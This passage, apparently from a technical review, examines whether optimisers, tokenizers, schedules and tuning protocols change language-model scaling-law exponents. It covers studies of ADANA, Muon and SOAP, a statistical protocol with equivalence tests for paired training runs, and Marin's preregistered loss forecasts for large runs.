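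A third study from 2025, by Shikai Qiu and colleagues, suggests that the shrinkage comes from tuning. With the learning rate and weight decay scaled properly, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a compute advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gains could disappear with the wrong scaling. Their rule sets weight decay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the network's width. Someone who tunes Muon on a small model and reuses its weight decay on a wide one could therefore wrongly conclude that Muon itself scales badly.

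Some newer optimisers remove the need to tune weight decay. The method in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* rescales each weight matrix after every update, which undoes the shrinkage from weight decay almost exactly, so the researchers could drop that setting.

At least part of that method's growing advantage over its Muon baseline may come from a growing error in the baseline rather than a better exponent. The baseline's transfer rules adjusted the learning rate for width and depth, but not for training length.

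### The tuning protocol can decide the winner

Studies ranked the same optimisers differently even before there were scaling laws for optimisers. Choi and colleagues (2019), whose work the lecture notes *Benchmarking Optimizers* describe, asked why. They started from the fact that some optimisers contain others as special cases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which just steps along the gradient, is the momentum method with zero momentum. The momentum method is in turn a limiting case of some variants of Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW descends. With unlimited tuning, the more general method therefore never does worse than its special case.

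Earlier experiments had found differences between optimisers, but Choi and colleagues showed that those experiments had tuned too little, often only the learning rate. When they also tuned the momentum and a small constant in Adam's denominator, using the same procedure for every optimiser, the differences either vanished or favoured the more general optimiser over its special cases, as theory predicts. They concluded that the result of a comparison depends partly on the search space, the number of trials and how the trials are chosen.

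AlgoPerf is a benchmark that ranks externally tuned training methods separately from those that set their own hyperparameters. Among the externally tuned methods, a version of Shampoo reached the benchmark's targets about 28 per cent faster than a baseline similar to AdamW, averaged over eight tasks. Each task has one fixed target, such as a given error rate in image classification, so the comparison is fair at one scale but doesn't measure the scaling exponent. Two optimisers with different exponents would swap places at some other target.

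Volkova and colleagues met only part of this standard. They retuned the learning rate at every size but kept the other settings from the smallest model. For AdamW, the rule found by Bergsma and colleagues implies that the fraction of each weight removed per step by weight decay should be about 2.5 times smaller at 200 tokens per parameter than at 30. A single weight decay value is therefore unlikely to suit every run, which could bias the comparison if the mismatch hurts some optimisers more than others.

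### Why acceleration could change the exponent

Volkova and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly, and there the optimiser does change the exponent. The loss is quadratic, with high curvature in some directions and almost none in others. Let λ be the curvature in a direction multiplied by the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in that direction by (1 − λ), so after k steps it has mostly removed the error in directions with λ above about 1/k. If directions with λ below u account for a share of the initial loss proportional to u^ω, the remaining loss falls as k^(−ω).

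A model of limited size can learn only some of the directions, and the others leave a loss that no amount of training removes. Adding the two parts to the irreducible loss gives a formula like Chinchilla's:

loss = floor + (a term set by model size) + (a term that falls as k^(−ω))

This holds until the model has learned its flattest direction, after which the last term falls exponentially.

Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent builds up speed in directions where successive gradients agree. In the same problem, its exponent is ω + 1 instead of ω, so the curve is steeper rather than shifted by a constant factor.

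To reconcile this with their shared β, the researchers assume that a further power law converts the toy problem's loss into a language model's loss, and they choose the power separately for each optimiser so that the exponents match. The theory is therefore compatible with a shared β, but the researchers don't derive β's being shared from it. If the same conversion applied to both methods, acceleration would multiply β by 1 + 1/ω.

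Acceleration also relies on accurate gradients, and language-model training uses noisy ones. AdamW's usual momentum averages gradients over only about ten steps. With small batches, the true gradient hardly changes in that time, so the average mostly reproduces the current gradient and works like SGD with a different learning rate. Nesterov's method avoids this by averaging over more steps as training goes on, but with noisy gradients the noise accumulates and training can diverge.

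### ADANA

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, designed ADANA to get some of the benefit of acceleration without the divergence. At step t its momentum averages over about t/8 steps, so its memory always covers about an eighth of the run so far. The update combines the current gradient g with the momentum m, and divides both by the usual AdamW denominator:

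update ∝ (g + (1 + t)^(1−κ) · m) / √v

Here v is the running average of the squared gradient, and the constant κ damps the momentum. At κ = 0 the method is close to Nesterov's method and diverges in a standard toy model of scaling. At κ = 1 it gains nothing over SGD. Between a threshold set by the data and 1, it is stable and faster than SGD. In the toy model, t steps reduce the loss about as much as t^(2−κ) steps of SGD. Ferbach and colleagues found that κ = 0.85 worked best for language models, which gives an exponent of 1.15.

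If that carried over exactly to transformers, ADANA's β would be 1.15 times AdamW's, or 0.42 instead of 0.366 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The allocation exponent would rise from 0.51 to 0.55 and the loss exponent from 0.178 to 0.19. ADANA's compute multiplier would grow by a factor of about 1.6 for every thousandfold increase in compute.

Ferbach and colleagues trained models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. ADANA beat AdamW at every size, and at the largest sizes AdamW needed about 1.4 times the compute to match it. About a tenth came from a weight-decay schedule that AdamW can also use, and the gain over AdamW with that schedule was still over 30 per cent. ADANA's advantage grew with scale when κ was 0.85 or above but shrank when κ was 0.8 or below.

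The paper's own fits seem to contradict the claim that ADANA's advantage over AdamW grows. A power law with a shared floor gave exponents of 0.074 for AdamW and 0.075 for ADANA. A more flexible formula with two power laws also gave nearly equal exponents, and the paper concluded that the gap looked like a constant shift.

But very small differences in these exponents matter. The two simple power laws imply a compute multiplier for ADANA of about 1.23 for the smallest model and 1.38 for the largest, so an exponent difference of 0.001 makes the multiplier grow by 12 per cent over a roughly 5,000-fold range of compute. Rounding in the published exponents could erase that growth or double it. Relaxing the upper limit on the assumed floor also moved AdamW's exponent from 0.048 to 0.074, a change 26 times as large as the gap between the optimisers.

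The fitted exponents therefore don't rule out a growing advantage. But 12 per cent growth is much less than the roughly 80 per cent the toy model implies over the same range, so the toy model probably overstates the gain for models trained at the compute-optimal length.

Batch size may also affect the trend. With batches eight times larger, ADANA did badly in the smallest models, which then trained for fewer than 2,000 steps, and improved steadily as model size increased. Poor performance only in the small runs would look like a better exponent.

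### Training for much longer

An exponent in training tokens is easier to measure when the model size is fixed and the runs are much longer. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), Everett and Qiu trained models of 51, 124 and 253 million parameters on up to 256, 32 and 8 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, respectively. They retuned the learning rate for every optimiser at every size and length. For each ADANA run, they worked out how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Everett also co-wrote the ADANA paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

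The number of tokens AdamW needed grew as a power of the number ADANA needed. With a weight-decay schedule and a shorter memory at the very end of the run, the exponent was 1.20, 1.16 and 1.15 for the three model sizes, close to the predicted 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, making a run 256 times longer multiplies ADANA's token advantage by about 2.3. With ordinary weight decay, the exponents were 1.15, 1.06 and 1.03. The exponent may fall with model size because the larger models were trained over a shorter range of lengths, or because the effect weakens in larger models.

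At most run lengths, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP. SOAP's advantage rose to about 1.9 times in the smallest model at 128 times the usual run length, which may be the start of a trend. ADANA needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as Muon in short runs but fewer in the longest.

Everett and Qiu also checked whether ADANA's growing advantage came from a badly tuned AdamW. On the 51-million-parameter model, they retuned the window over which AdamW averages squared gradients for every run length. The best window rose from 20 steps to 1,280, and retuning lowered the loss by 0.0033 nats in runs 128 times the usual length. ADANA's advantage still grew against this stronger baseline.

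The measurement has other limits. Several of the longest ADANA runs reached lower losses than any AdamW run, so the comparison extrapolates AdamW's curve. All the main runs used one batch size and one random seed. In a separate test at 8 times the usual length, ADANA's loss started to rise at smaller batches than AdamW's, so its advantage may be smaller for developers who train with large batches.

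Their fits also show that the formula itself can hide or create a difference between optimisers. The Chinchilla formula left a typical error of 0.014 nats and missed the losses in a systematic pattern, too high at both ends and too low in the middle. A newer formula reduced the error to 0.003:

L = E + [A·N^(−m/k) + B·D^(−β)]^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Other values of k let the benefit of more data depend on the model's size. Everett and Qiu gave each optimiser its own A, B, β and k but made them share E and m, because three model sizes were too few to estimate a separate size exponent for each. When they left out one model size and predicted its loss from the others, the typical error rose to 0.06 nats. Their results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about training length but very little about model size.

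Even along the length axis, a faster fall in loss can be hard to distinguish from a lower final loss. To separate them, Everett and Qiu assumed different gaps between the final losses of ADANA and AdamW and refitted the exponents for each gap. ADANA's β was higher than AdamW's across the whole range of gaps consistent with the data, including gaps that favoured AdamW. This is the best evidence so far that an optimiser can change an exponent in real language models.

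### Do the two results conflict?

The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. The Llama-family runs of Volkova and colleagues and those of Everett and Qiu used similar networks and text from the same web dataset. The shared law gave Muon a data factor of 1.41, against a measured advantage of 1.4 to 1.7, and SOAP a factor of 1.75, against 1.3 to 1.7. Both studies found a roughly constant factor for these two optimisers, whose momentum has a fixed length.

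Volkova and colleagues did not test an optimiser with a growing memory, and might not have detected its effect if they had. If ADANA's advantage grows as the 0.15 power of training length, it increases by only a third between 30 and 200 tokens per parameter. This increase is about as large as the uncertainty they report for Shampoo's ρ_D on the OLMo-2 family, and smaller than the difference between Muon's two values.

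The shared law conflicts with Everett and Qiu's measurements when it is extended to very long runs. SOAP's ρ_N of 0.95 on the OLMo-2 family gives it a small penalty that more data never removes, while the benefit of its ρ_D shrinks along with the data term. For a 51-million-parameter model, the formula predicts that AdamW catches up at about 100 times the usual training length, though the error in ρ_N alone could change that length by a factor of about three. Near that length, Everett and Qiu measured SOAP as about 1.9 times as efficient as AdamW, with its advantage still growing.

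Some of this may come from the different architecture and text. But Volkova and colleagues warn that their factors hold only within the range they fitted, which stops at 10 times the usual length. A constant factor therefore describes Muon and SOAP reasonably well near the compute-optimal length, but it is a poor basis for predictions about a small model trained on a hundred times more text.

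## How do you test whether a setting changes the law?

The optimiser studies reached different conclusions partly because they covered different ranges of training length and measured different things. A test of a tokenizer, context length, schedule or optimiser therefore has to start from the forecast it will serve. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the quantity that matters: the allocation exponent, the loss exponent, or the predicted loss at a target scale.
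2. Before training anything, set a margin below which a difference in that quantity would not matter.
3. Train two arms, one for each value of the setting, at the same compute budgets, and tune the other hyperparameters separately in each arm.
4. Repeat some runs with different random seeds to measure the noise.
5. Fit one law to both arms, with and without a term that lets the effect of the setting change with compute.
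6. Compare the predictions of the two fits, not their parameters.
7. Hold out the largest runs and see which fit predicts them better.

### The quantity and the margin

An error of the same size matters much more in the loss exponent than in the allocation exponent. Suppose a forecaster knows the law up to 10^21 FLOPs and extrapolates to 10^24 with the refitted Chinchilla formula. An error of 0.05 in the allocation exponent makes the planned model about 1.4 times too large or too small, but this wastes only about 4 per cent of the compute because loss changes little near the best size. An error of 0.05 in the loss exponent makes the forecast of the reducible loss wrong by a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of seven.

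In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the isoFLOP points for Meta's Llama 3 models off the published plot and extrapolated them to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the budget of the largest model. Fitting the usual parabolas gave an optimal number of training tokens about 60 per cent higher than fitting the whole loss formula did. Using the parabolas' estimate would have wasted 6.5 per cent of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

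For the predicted loss, it helps to choose the margin as a compute multiplier m and then convert it:

margin in nats ≈ reducible loss × loss exponent × ln m

A tolerance of 10 per cent in compute (m = 1.1) is about 0.013 nats at 10^20 FLOPs but only 0.0024 nats at 10^24.

### Paired runs and noise

Both arms should use the same budgets, training documents, document order and test text. Luck in the documents, their order or the test text then shifts both losses in the same direction and largely cancels in the difference. Without pairing, if the random seed typically moves each loss by σ, the gap between two runs varies by √2·σ.

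Repeating runs with different seeds takes the least compute at small budgets. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence that the scatter in six real isoFLOP experiments changed with the budget, so a researcher can reasonably apply noise measured in small runs to larger ones.

The spacing of the budgets matters more than their number. If s is the typical scatter of the gaps around a fitted line and x is log₁₀C, the standard error of the slope is

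s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Doubling the range of log₁₀C halves the standard error, while doubling the number of budgets within the same range reduces it by only about 30 per cent.

Faulty fitting can also make an interval far too narrow. To measure the uncertainty of the Chinchilla exponents, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing 240 runs with replacement from their 240. The allocation exponent had a standard error of 0.018. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used a bootstrap, but their fitting routine averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. In every resample the parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the interval came out about 50 times too narrow. With intervals like that, almost any change of setting would seem to change the exponent.

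When intervals are computed correctly, the allocation exponent is hard to test directly. If each arm has 240 runs and the arms are independent, the difference between their exponents has a standard error of about 0.025. If the true exponents are equal, each arm would need about 3,300 runs to give an 80 per cent chance of confirming that the exponents differ by less than 0.02. Pairing would reduce this number, but few studies could run even a quarter as many.

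### One law, with and without an interaction

Let L(C, s) be the lowest loss at budget C, with s = 0 for the baseline arm and s = 1 for the changed one. One law for both arms is

L(C, s) = E + K·C^(−γ) + s·[u + v·log₁₀(C/C₀)]

Here γ is the loss exponent, u is the gap between the arms at a reference budget C₀, and v is the change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute. The v term is the interaction between setting and compute; if v is zero, the setting adds the same amount to the loss at every budget. Subtracting one arm's loss from the other's removes E, K and γ, so a researcher can estimate v by regressing the paired gaps on log₁₀C.

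A gap that changes with compute does not prove that the exponent has changed. If one recipe simply has a constant compute multiplier over the other, the gap shrinks as C^(−γ), in proportion to the reducible loss. If the floor also differs, the gap is

ΔE + ΔK·C^(−γ)

and it can even change sign while both arms keep the same γ. To test the exponent itself, a researcher has to compare this form with one in which each arm has its own γ.

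Comparing the fitted parameters one at a time is misleading, because they trade off against one another, as they did in the five optimiser fits. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their E and β differed significantly from those of Hoffmann and colleagues, but their A, B and α did not. Yet the original law implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refit about 20. A joint test, which used the bootstrap to account for correlations between the parameters, decisively rejected the original values. The simplest joint comparison for a forecaster is the predicted loss, or the predicted best model size, at the target scale.

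### A worked example

Limisiewicz and colleagues report bits-per-byte results for a suitable pair of settings, Llama 3's BPE tokenizer and the same tokenizer with 90 per cent of its vocabulary disabled. The gap in the table is the loss with the reduced vocabulary minus the loss with the full one, so a positive value means the full vocabulary did better.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Gap (bits per byte) | Straight-line fit |
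|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.0184 | 0.0185 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 0.0167 | 0.0159 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 0.0118 | 0.0124 |
| 10^20 | 0.0093 | 0.0098 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 0.0068 | 0.0072 |
| 5 × 10^20 | 0.0051 | 0.0038 |
| 10^21 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 2 × 10^21 | −0.0013 | −0.0014 |

The line fitted to the gap has a slope of −0.0086 bits per byte for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 0.0004, and it crosses zero near 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs. The points scatter around the line by about 0.0008 bits per byte, or 0.0025 nats per token. Fitting a constant gap instead would leave nine times as much scatter. The reversal at the largest budget is small by itself, but the steady trend over eight budgets is hard to attribute to random seeds.

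Holding out the two largest budgets gives the same answer. A line fitted to the other six predicts gaps of 0.0016 and −0.0009 for those two, close to the measured 0.0006 and −0.0013. A constant gap predicts 0.0114 for both. The line fitted to all eight points, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOPs, gives a gap of about −0.016, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.019 to −0.013.

That interval is valid only if the trend stays linear, the errors are independent and have the same variance at every budget, and no bias varies with compute.

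The first assumption has some support. The penalty that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted for a compression rate T is F·[ln(C^δ·T/T₀)]². Subtracting the penalties for two tokenizers, with rates T₁ and T₂, cancels the squared term in ln C:

gap = F·ln(T₁/T₂)·[2δ·ln C + ln(T₁T₂/T₀²)]

This is a straight line in log C. With the published constants, its slope is −0.0071 per tenfold increase in C, close to the measured slope. But the line crosses zero at about 10^20 FLOPs, so it gives a gap of −0.021 at 10^23 FLOPs.

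A line cannot hold indefinitely, though, because the gap would grow without limit while the loss falls more and more slowly. If both arms instead share one exponent, the gap follows ΔE + ΔK·C^(−γ) and levels off. With the study's γ of 0.181, this form fits the eight points slightly worse than the line, with a scatter of 0.0012, and predicts the two held-out budgets less well. But it gives a gap of only −0.006 at 10^23. By the study's fitted power law, full BPE would need about 1.6 times the compute to close that gap and almost four times to close the larger one predicted by the line. Although the line fits better, the eight points are not enough to determine where the trend starts to bend.

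The errors may not be independent either. Each loss is the lowest among several model sizes, so it depends on how close the grid came to the best size. Neighbouring budgets use many of the same sizes, so that error could persist from one budget to the next. If so, the true standard error is larger than 0.0004.

Bias is the most serious problem, because the standard error measures only the scatter around the line and so misses it. Limisiewicz and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size, so their arms fail the third step of the procedure. By the Step Law, their learning rate at 10^19 FLOPs was about three times too low for full BPE and slightly further off for the shortened tokens. Under the penalty assumed earlier for a mistuned rate, this could produce between a fifth and two fifths of the change in the gap. Retuned runs at the two ends of the range would show how much of the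 slope remains.

Other tokenizers in the same study give a partial check. With 75 per cent of the vocabulary disabled, which shortens the tokens by about half as much, the slope is −0.0036. With SuperBPE, which has longer tokens, the slope is +0.0024. Both signs are consistent with the best token length falling as compute grows, but SuperBPE's slope is only a quarter of what the fitted penalty implies. All three comparisons use the same full-BPE runs, so they are not independent.

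### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. In a small or noisy study, the result will often not be significant even if there is a real difference. If Limisiewicz and colleagues had trained only at the three largest budgets, the slope would have been −0.0106, steeper than in the full data, but with three points the 95 per cent interval would have run from −0.042 to +0.021. They could truthfully have reported no significant interaction between the tokenizer and compute, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that the tokenizer doesn't matter.

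An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test, and the researcher must reject this assumption in both directions. To do so, the researcher computes a 90 per cent confidence interval and declares the arms equivalent, at the usual 5 per cent error rate, only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 per cent because each of the two one-sided tests uses 5 per cent.

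If a forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.005 bits per byte at 10^23 FLOPs, which is 1.7 powers of ten beyond the largest run, the margin for the slope is about ±0.003. The last two rows of the table are invented to show the other possible outcomes.

| Evidence | 90% interval for the slope | Zero inside the interval? | Interval inside ±0.003? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight budgets | −0.0093 to −0.0079 | No | No | The setting matters |
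| Three largest budgets | −0.026 to +0.005 | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Invented | −0.001 to +0.001 | Yes | Yes | Negligible |
| Invented | +0.0005 to +0.002 | No | Yes | Real but negligible |

A paper would report "no significant difference" for both the three-budget study and the third row, but only the third row justifies ignoring the setting. The fourth row shows the opposite mistake, which is to treat a setting as important because a large, precise study found a significant effect, even though the effect is too small to affect the forecast.

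The margin has to apply at the target scale. Two arms can be equivalent at every budget in a study and still differ by more than the margin at larger ones, so testing the gaps alone is not enough for an extrapolation. The forecaster needs the interval for the slope, or for the predicted gap at the target.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can rarely run these tests on published results. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws in language, vision and other fields and counted what each one reported. (This is a different Li from those behind the Step Law and the kernel-regression study.)

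| Reported detail | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| Training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Evaluation | 29 |
| Curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Losses or model checkpoints | 17 |

Only 13 of the papers trained models above 2 billion parameters. Most of the papers that gave the number of points behind each fit used fewer than 50, and more than half of all the papers reported no meaningful check of the scaling law.

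The survey's checklist has four parts: the form of the law, the training set-up, the collection of losses, and the fitting algorithm. The questions most relevant to nuisance variables are how the researchers chose the hyperparameters, whether those change with scale, and how they counted parameters and compute. The checklist is about reporting, so it does not include a margin or repeated seeds.

Li and colleagues then refitted the Chinchilla formula while changing one decision at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Several decisions moved the law as much as a change of tokenizer or optimiser might:

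- **Range of runs.** When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum above 10^22 FLOPs was below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Dropping their largest models also shifted the optimum a lot.
- **Starting values.** On the Chinchilla data, a fit that started from the published constants ended almost where it began, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.
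- **Checkpoints.** Adding losses from the middle of runs sometimes made the fits more stable, but not reliably.

A paired test should use the same fitting code, starting values and ranges for both arms, and include model sizes on both sides of each arm's optimum. Otherwise the fitting can create a difference that the setting did not cause. Closeness to the published Chinchilla law, which Li and colleagues often used as a reference, is poor evidence that a fit is right, because the law's constants came from a fitting routine that stopped too early.

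The fit does not have to depend on starting values. For any fixed α and β, the Chinchilla formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares gives their best values directly. Czech and colleagues therefore search only over the exponents α and β, on a grid fine enough to be nearly exhaustive.

They also found that isoFLOP parabolas are biased even without noise. The true curve is lopsided when α and β differ, so the parabola's lowest point is off by the same factor at every budget. For the published Chinchilla constants, with model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best size, the estimated exponent was right but the estimated best amount of text was about 5 per cent too low. With α = 0.46 and β = 0.15, it was 23 per cent too low. This bias doesn't affect a paired test of the allocation exponent, but only if the sizes are centred on the optimum at every budget. It may affect a test of the best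 model size if the setting changes α or β. In the Llama 3 data, budgets with off-centre sizes or weakly curved parabolas caused nearly all of the misallocation.

### Should each arm have its own learning-rate search?

Li and colleagues recommend a fixed learning rate or one set by a formula, which seems to contradict the third step. In their models, searching for the best rate at every size and data budget gave a less stable fit than using one rate throughout. They suspect that the search added noise because the best rate usually fell between the values they tried, at a different distance from the nearest one for each model.

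That is plausible, because their learning rates were up to a factor of two apart, so the nearest one could differ from the best by a factor of about 1.4. In the hypersphere study, a rate 25 per cent too high raised one model's loss by 0.023 nats, which implies an increase of about 0.055 nats for a rate that is off by a factor of 1.4. Noise of that size would hide most effects of a tokenizer or schedule.

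A stable fit can still be wrong, because a fixed learning rate produces an error that changes smoothly with scale and so looks like part of the law. In Li and colleagues' results, the law changed greatly depending on whether they fixed the rate that suited their largest models or the one that suited their smallest. They did not check the competing fits against larger held-out runs, and they note that the advice may fail at larger scales. Fitting a parabola through the losses at several rates removes most of the noise from a coarse search, and fitting a formula for the best rate separately in each arm makes most of the searching unnecessary.

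### A full protocol from particle physics

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) follows this approach in high-energy physics (HEP). The models are transformers that identify which kind of particle produced a jet, a spray of particles in a collider. Each particle in a jet acts as a token, with about 43 to a jet, and the training set holds some 11 billion simulated jets. The researchers wanted to compare training objectives and input types without poor tuning deciding the result.

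They first applied μP with a correction for depth, and confirmed with sweeps that the best learning rate no longer depended on model size. At one reference size they then varied the learning rate η, batch size b and number of training jets D, and fitted

best η = η₀ · (b/500)^κ · (2 × 10^7 / D)^λ

They fitted this rule separately for each variant and got different values. A model trained only to classify jets had η₀ = 0.00029, κ = 0.55 and λ = 0.17, while a model with four additional training tasks had η₀ = 0.00061, κ = 0.43 and λ = 0.10. A shared learning rate would have been wrong by about a factor of two for one of them. The best batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of jets for the second model, whereas batch size hardly mattered for the first unless the run had very few steps.

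With these rules, the researchers trained a grid of model sizes and data budgets without searching again for each run. They also chose the ratio of width to depth from separate scans. For the model with additional tasks, they estimated the allocation exponent in three ways:

| Method | Allocation exponent a |
|---|---|
| Lower envelope of the training curves | 0.52 ± 0.01 |
| IsoFLOP parabolas | 0.55 ± 0.02 |
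| Fit of the whole loss formula | 0.49 ± 0.03 |

An earlier study of the same kind of tagger found 0.10. It also repeated its data on oversized networks, so tuning alone may not explain the difference. The three new estimates come from the same runs but differ by up to 0.06, more than their stated errors can explain. A claim that a setting moves the exponent by less than 0.06 should hold under all three methods.

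The researchers also tested the methods on a synthetic problem with a known irreducible loss of 0.0100. Fitting a power law with a floor to the end of the lower envelope gave 0.0101, while fitting the whole formula gave 0.011. They therefore prefer to fit the envelope directly, whereas Czech and colleagues prefer to fit the whole formula. They disagree because their tests differ. Czech and colleagues generated their synthetic losses from the Chinchilla formula, so the formula was correct by construction. The particle-physics test used real trained networks, and no single set of constants matched every stage of their progress. Since nobody knows how well the formula describes a new setting, it makes sense to run both methods and treat the difference between their results as part of the uncertainty.

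The comparison then used each variant's compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss it could reach at each compute budget. The additional tasks lowered the classification loss for a given number of jets, but they raised the training time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet and shifted the optimum towards larger models trained on less data. Comparing the variants at a single model size would therefore have been unfair to one of them. Along the frontiers, the model with additional tasks had the lower classification loss throughout the measured range.

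Richer inputs also lowered the loss, and *How to scale your HEP ML models* describes the frontiers as close to parallel, except for the variant with the poorest inputs, which was already near its floor. This is a claim of equivalence, but without a set margin for the exponents, a forecaster can't tell how large a difference the comparison rules out. The measured frontiers were also too far from their floors to estimate those floors reliably, so two variants whose losses fall in parallel over the measured range could still level off at different values.

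## When can a forecaster ignore these settings?

A forecaster can ignore most of these settings if the large run uses the same recipe as the small runs used for the fit. They matter if the recipe changes, or if the forecaster wants to predict a benchmark score instead of a loss.

### Forecasts within one recipe

The best public test comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. Its Delphi suite consists of models trained with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. *About Delphi* describes how the team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, which required 1/300 of the compute of the full run.

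By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss should fall by about 0.38 nats as compute rises 300-fold to 10^23 FLOPs. An error of 0.2 per cent in the loss is about 0.004 nats, or roughly 1 per cent of that fall, and is equivalent to misjudging the run's compute by about 11 per cent. These conversions are approximate because Delphi has its own constants.

The table compares the largest run with a model that Marin trained at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

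| Setting | 3 × 10^20 FLOPs | 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Llama 3's, 128,256 tokens | Same |
| Context length | 4,096 tokens | Same |
| Schedule | WSD, 10% warmup, 20% linear decay to zero | Same |
| Optimiser | AdamH | Same |
| Width and depth | 3,328 and 33 layers | 5,376 and 51 layers |
| Tokens per batch | 131,000 | 8.4 million |
| Learning-rate factor for training length | 0.74 | 0.19 |

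AdamH is a version of Adam that keeps each weight matrix at its initial norm, so the recipe needs no weight decay. The learning-rate factor is (2.5 billion / tokens)^0.3, and other transfer rules adjust the learning rate for the network's shape.

A forecaster can ignore a setting that has the same value in every run, provided its effect changes smoothly enough with compute for the fitted curve to follow it beyond the data. The fit absorbs the effect into its constants, so the forecast for a larger run already includes it. A tokenizer that added 0.02 bits per byte at every scale would make the models worse without making the forecasts less accurate. In earlier tests, Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* had found that cosine decay worked best and WSD was acceptable. Delphi could use WSD without harming its forecast because every run used it.

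The learning rate and batch size can't stay fixed in this way, because their best values change with scale. Before Delphi, Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the AdamW schedule that had worked at 8 billion. Most of the recipe transferred, but the loss became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had chosen the hyperparameters without tuning them. They stabilised the run mainly by normalising the vectors that attention compares, a change that Delphi then used at every size.

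Some settings also fail abruptly, which no power law would predict. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, varied only the learning rate of the token-embedding matrix in a small model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOPs. At the original rate, the largest spike in that matrix's gradient was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times the rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times the rate it was about 700 times the median and the spikes were still growing. Moving the embedding to a different optimiser solved the problem. In another test, removing a penalty on large output scores made the loss blow up, but only in runs trained well past the compute-optimal length, so a small study at the usual length would not have shown it.

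### Marin's forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

In spring 2026, Marin preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026) announced the forecast and the end of the run in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall reports that the final loss was within 1 per cent of the forecast. According to an automated summary of Liang's post, the run beat the forecast. If both are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

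By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 1 per cent error in predicted loss at 10^23 FLOPs is about 0.02 nats, equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.7. The forecast is still useful, because 0.02 nats is only about a twentieth of the expected fall in loss over a 300-fold extrapolation.

Marin's next forecast was for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, counting only active parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the public forecast, which was based on runs 300 times smaller. It predicted the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text. Hall reported in early September that the run was in line with predictions, and the run finished on 5 November.

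This run tests the scaling law less cleanly than Delphi did. According to Dial, the team changed the data mixture twice during training and extended the context from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Open Athena had expected such improvements and called the forecast a lower bound on performance. If the final score beats the forecast, it will be unclear how much of the difference comes from an error in the law and how much from the changes. Dial makes a similar point about Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model that also came within 1 per cent of its target. Its training mix held more code, which is easier to predict, so its loss isn't directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

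### Where a fixed recipe still fails

A forecast can fail within a single recipe if the planned run has a different ratio of tokens to parameters from the runs in the fit. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why. Suppose that every run uses k tokens per parameter, so D = kN. The Chinchilla formula becomes

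L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

If α and β are nearly equal, as they often are, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The fit can then determine the sum A + B/k^α, but not A and B separately.

For example, let both exponents be 0.35 and k be 20 tokens per parameter. At this ratio, the pairs A = 500, B = 2,000 and A = 800, B = 1,144 predict the same loss at every model size. For a billion-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by about 0.12 nats. A study at one ratio can therefore forecast larger runs at that ratio, but not longer training of the same model. The ratio varies a lot in practice. Marin's three mixture-of-experts runs used about 60, 5,000 and 780 tokens per active parameter, and Delphi's grid went down to about one token per parameter in the 3 × 10^20 run in the table.

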